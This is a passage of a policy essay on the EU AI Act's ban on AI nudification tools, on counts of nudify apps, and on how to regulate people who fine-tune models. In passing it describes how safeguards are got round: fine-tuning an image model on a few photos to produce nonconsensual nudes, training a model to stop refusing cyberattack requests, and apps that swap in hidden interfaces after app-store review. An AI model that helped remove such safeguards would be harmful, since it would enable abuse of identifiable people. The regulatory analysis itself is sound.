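The ban that took effect on December 2 is in the same regulation that eased the staff-knowledge duty. It prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. It sets no threshold for compute, revenue or number of users, so it covers the smallest companies as well as large ones. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the EU agreed on the ban after an outcry over nude images made with Grok, the chatbot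 of Elon Musk's company xAI.

A supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without "significant technical modification". A photo editor would be lawful if its filter reliably blocked such requests and its maker fixed reported gaps, but unlawful if it had no filter. A company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material. The AI Act does not apply to people using AI privately, so national law would apply to a teenager who used AI to undress a classmate in a photo.

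Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But Article 99 of the AI Act applies the lower of the two figures to small and medium-sized companies, so a nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. The lower cap makes sense for an honest start-up that mislabels a chatbot, but a company whose whole business is illegal could be fined less than a month's turnover, so authorities would also need to shut down its service.

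Researchers have counted nudify services in several ways, and their totals differ greatly. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (Tech Transparency Project, 2026) describes a test with four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with parental controls. The testers searched Apple's and Google's app stores for 14 terms, tried the first 15 results for each, and found 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put them into sexual videos. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of linked apps and websites and an earlier count of apps in the two stores. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimates the industry's income.

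| What the count covers | Number | Reach or income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps available to the teenage test accounts, October 2026 | 135 | 5.5 billion downloads, $3.9 billion in revenue | Tech Transparency Project |
| Apps in the two main stores, earlier in 2026 | About 38 | 483 million downloads | Gangwar |
| Apps and websites in one network, November 2026 | More than 400 | Unknown | Gangwar |
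| Dedicated nudification services, 2025 | More than 200 | Unknown | *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* |
| Nudification industry, 2025 | Unknown | Up to $36 million a year | Mantzarlis |
| Models for making images of particular people, 2025 | Almost 35,000 | About 15 million downloads | Hawkins and colleagues |

The largest figures greatly overstate the use of these apps for nudification. The 135 apps average about 41 million downloads each, and many are general photo or video editors that most people use for something else. The revenue figure counts everything these apps earned. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the 135 include apps that could only put people in bikinis or lingerie. The $36 million estimate is probably closer to the size of the dedicated business, though it is more than a year old. None of these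 figures measures the number of victims.

Many products can come from only a few developers. Gangwar reports that researchers traced the network of 400 apps and websites to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. A regulator who had treated each one as the work of a separate small developer would have opened 400 cases instead of one. According to Radar Digital's *More than 400 AI apps and sites were hiding abusive deepfakes* (2026), the apps presented themselves as language courses, fitness programs or animal portrait generators, and could load a different interface from an outside server. An app store that tests apps only before approving them would miss this change.

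Pressure on app stores has nevertheless had some effect. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, reports that Apple removed several apps in July after facing legal action for allegedly allowing them. It removed 19 more services after journalists exposed the network. Apple also tightened its rules on hidden features three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. But the investigators found that apps kept working on their test phones after the stores removed them. Both stores also base age ratings on developers' own descriptions, so a developer can get a rating suitable for children by leaving out what the app does.

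Many services never go through an app store. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members. But the count includes matches from pages that only advertised a nudification tool beside the member's portrait, and from search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. The EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply only to the very largest, while these sites are small and often outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues therefore want to require app stores, payment companies, website hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

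The ban is also unclear about open-weight models. An ordinary image model might refuse or be unable to make a nude image of a particular woman until somebody trains it for 15 minutes on 20 photos of her. If that training counts as a significant technical modification, the maker of the base model is not responsible for the result. Otherwise, almost every maker of an open image model might need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which nobody knows how to build reliably. The regulation's preamble says that corrective measures should take open-source release into account, which favors the first reading. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

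A ban on a use avoids the need to add up the effects of many developers, because each violation is wrong by itself. It suits harms that an investigator can recognize from the output. It would be much harder to apply to software that finds security flaws, since a hospital's own staff and a criminal attacking the hospital may ask it for the same thing.

### Rules for people who modify models

Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare three ways of dealing with downstream modifiers in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. A government could regulate the modifiers directly, require base model makers to limit the risk from modification, or add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause.

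Regulating small developers directly lets an agency act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the base model's maker. But it covers far more people, and many of them know too little about the original model to assess what they have changed. Placing duties on the makers of base models keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on precautions that several already take. But these duties are hard to apply to downloaded models, and they might lead a cautious maker to forbid modification altogether. Tort law can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but it applies only after the harm, and a victim may find it hard to prove that a particular modification caused it.

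Williams, Schuett and Anderljung recommend starting with voluntary guidance, putting duties on the makers of base models, and monitoring developers who modify those models to see whether they need rules too. One duty on makers would be to leave a safety margin for improvements that others may add. This seems sensible, because research they cite found that most techniques for improving a finished model raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. If a regulator used that factor of five as the margin, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would apply to base models from 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

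If rules for modifiers became necessary, they would apply only to someone who knowingly and significantly weakened the safeguards of a model the law already covered, or who had another reason to think that changing such a model could create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason might be a warning from the maker, a large improvement in the model's performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute, perhaps 10% of the threshold for base models. The modifier would have to register and show either that the change had not made the model too dangerous or that new safeguards had dealt with the danger.

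The legal software company described earlier would have no duties under this test. Its base model is above the EU threshold, but its own training used far less than 10% of that threshold, and training on court decisions is unlikely to make a model more dangerous. A company that trained the same base model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks would have to register, even if it used less compute. The test therefore does better than the Commission's one-third rule at distinguishing harmless changes from dangerous ones. But like consequence scanning, it relies on what modifiers know and admit.

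The condition that the law must already cover the base model has a larger drawback. It keeps the rules narrow, as intended, but would probably exempt everyone who fine-tunes an image model to make fake nudes, because image models usually take far less compute than the largest language models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung wrote in March 2025 that verified cases of harm from modified models were surprisingly scarce. Two months later, Hawkins and colleagues published their count of almost 35,000 models. The count does not include images or victims, but many of the models' descriptions showed that their makers intended sexual use. This is a good reason to address the harm by banning that use, and to reserve registration for those who modify powerful models.

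### Objections from small firms and open-source developers

The most common objection is that even the minimum cost of compliance could end a volunteer's project. Some small developers would give up and others would ignore the law, so regulation could stop useful work without improving safety much. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung take this objection seriously, and also warn that if thousands of modifiers had to submit detailed safety arguments, there would not be enough experts to write and check them. The numbers can grow quickly. By their figures, Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models went from about 1,000 customer organizations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

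Europe has tried to answer this objection by scaling duties to company size. Under the July 2026 regulation, small companies can describe a high-risk AI system on a simplified form and match their quality management to their size, as long as they provide the required protection. The same relief now extends to somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 staff. This reduces paperwork, but a small company must still find out whether its system is high-risk, which may require a lawyer.

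Open-source developers object that they cannot control what strangers do with a model they give away, and that they earn nothing from it. The European Commission explains that the EU exempts them from most documentation duties only if they make no money from the model. A company that builds on an exempt open model is not entitled to the information about abilities and limits that it would get with a closed model. The small firms that most need help judging their own changes to a model may therefore have the least information about it.

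Honest developers can also weaken safeguards by accident. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models more likely to comply with dangerous requests. A rule that punished any loss of safeguards would penalize a company that had only trained a model to summarize invoices. Requiring developers to run a simple test and fix any problems it finds would be fairer, provided that someone supplies the test.

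Duties on suppliers can hurt small developers too. A host that faces fines for every harmful model may delete anything doubtful, and a base-model maker may allow modification only by large customers it trusts. Monitoring could also require companies to store customers' conversations for long periods. These measures would burden people who have done nothing wrong, and they could strengthen the largest AI companies. Developers who modify models also improve safety, for instance when a security firm adapts a model to defend computer networks.

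Hosts could do most of the testing by running a short automatic test on each new model and sending the developer the results. At an assumed $2 of computing per model, testing all of the roughly 2,500 models that appear on Hugging Face each day would cost about $1.8 million a year. The host could hold back only models that had clearly lost their safeguards against serious harm, until their developers responded. Volunteer developers would pay nothing and would rarely need to do anything. Developers who wanted to avoid the test could still share their models privately or through a host abroad.
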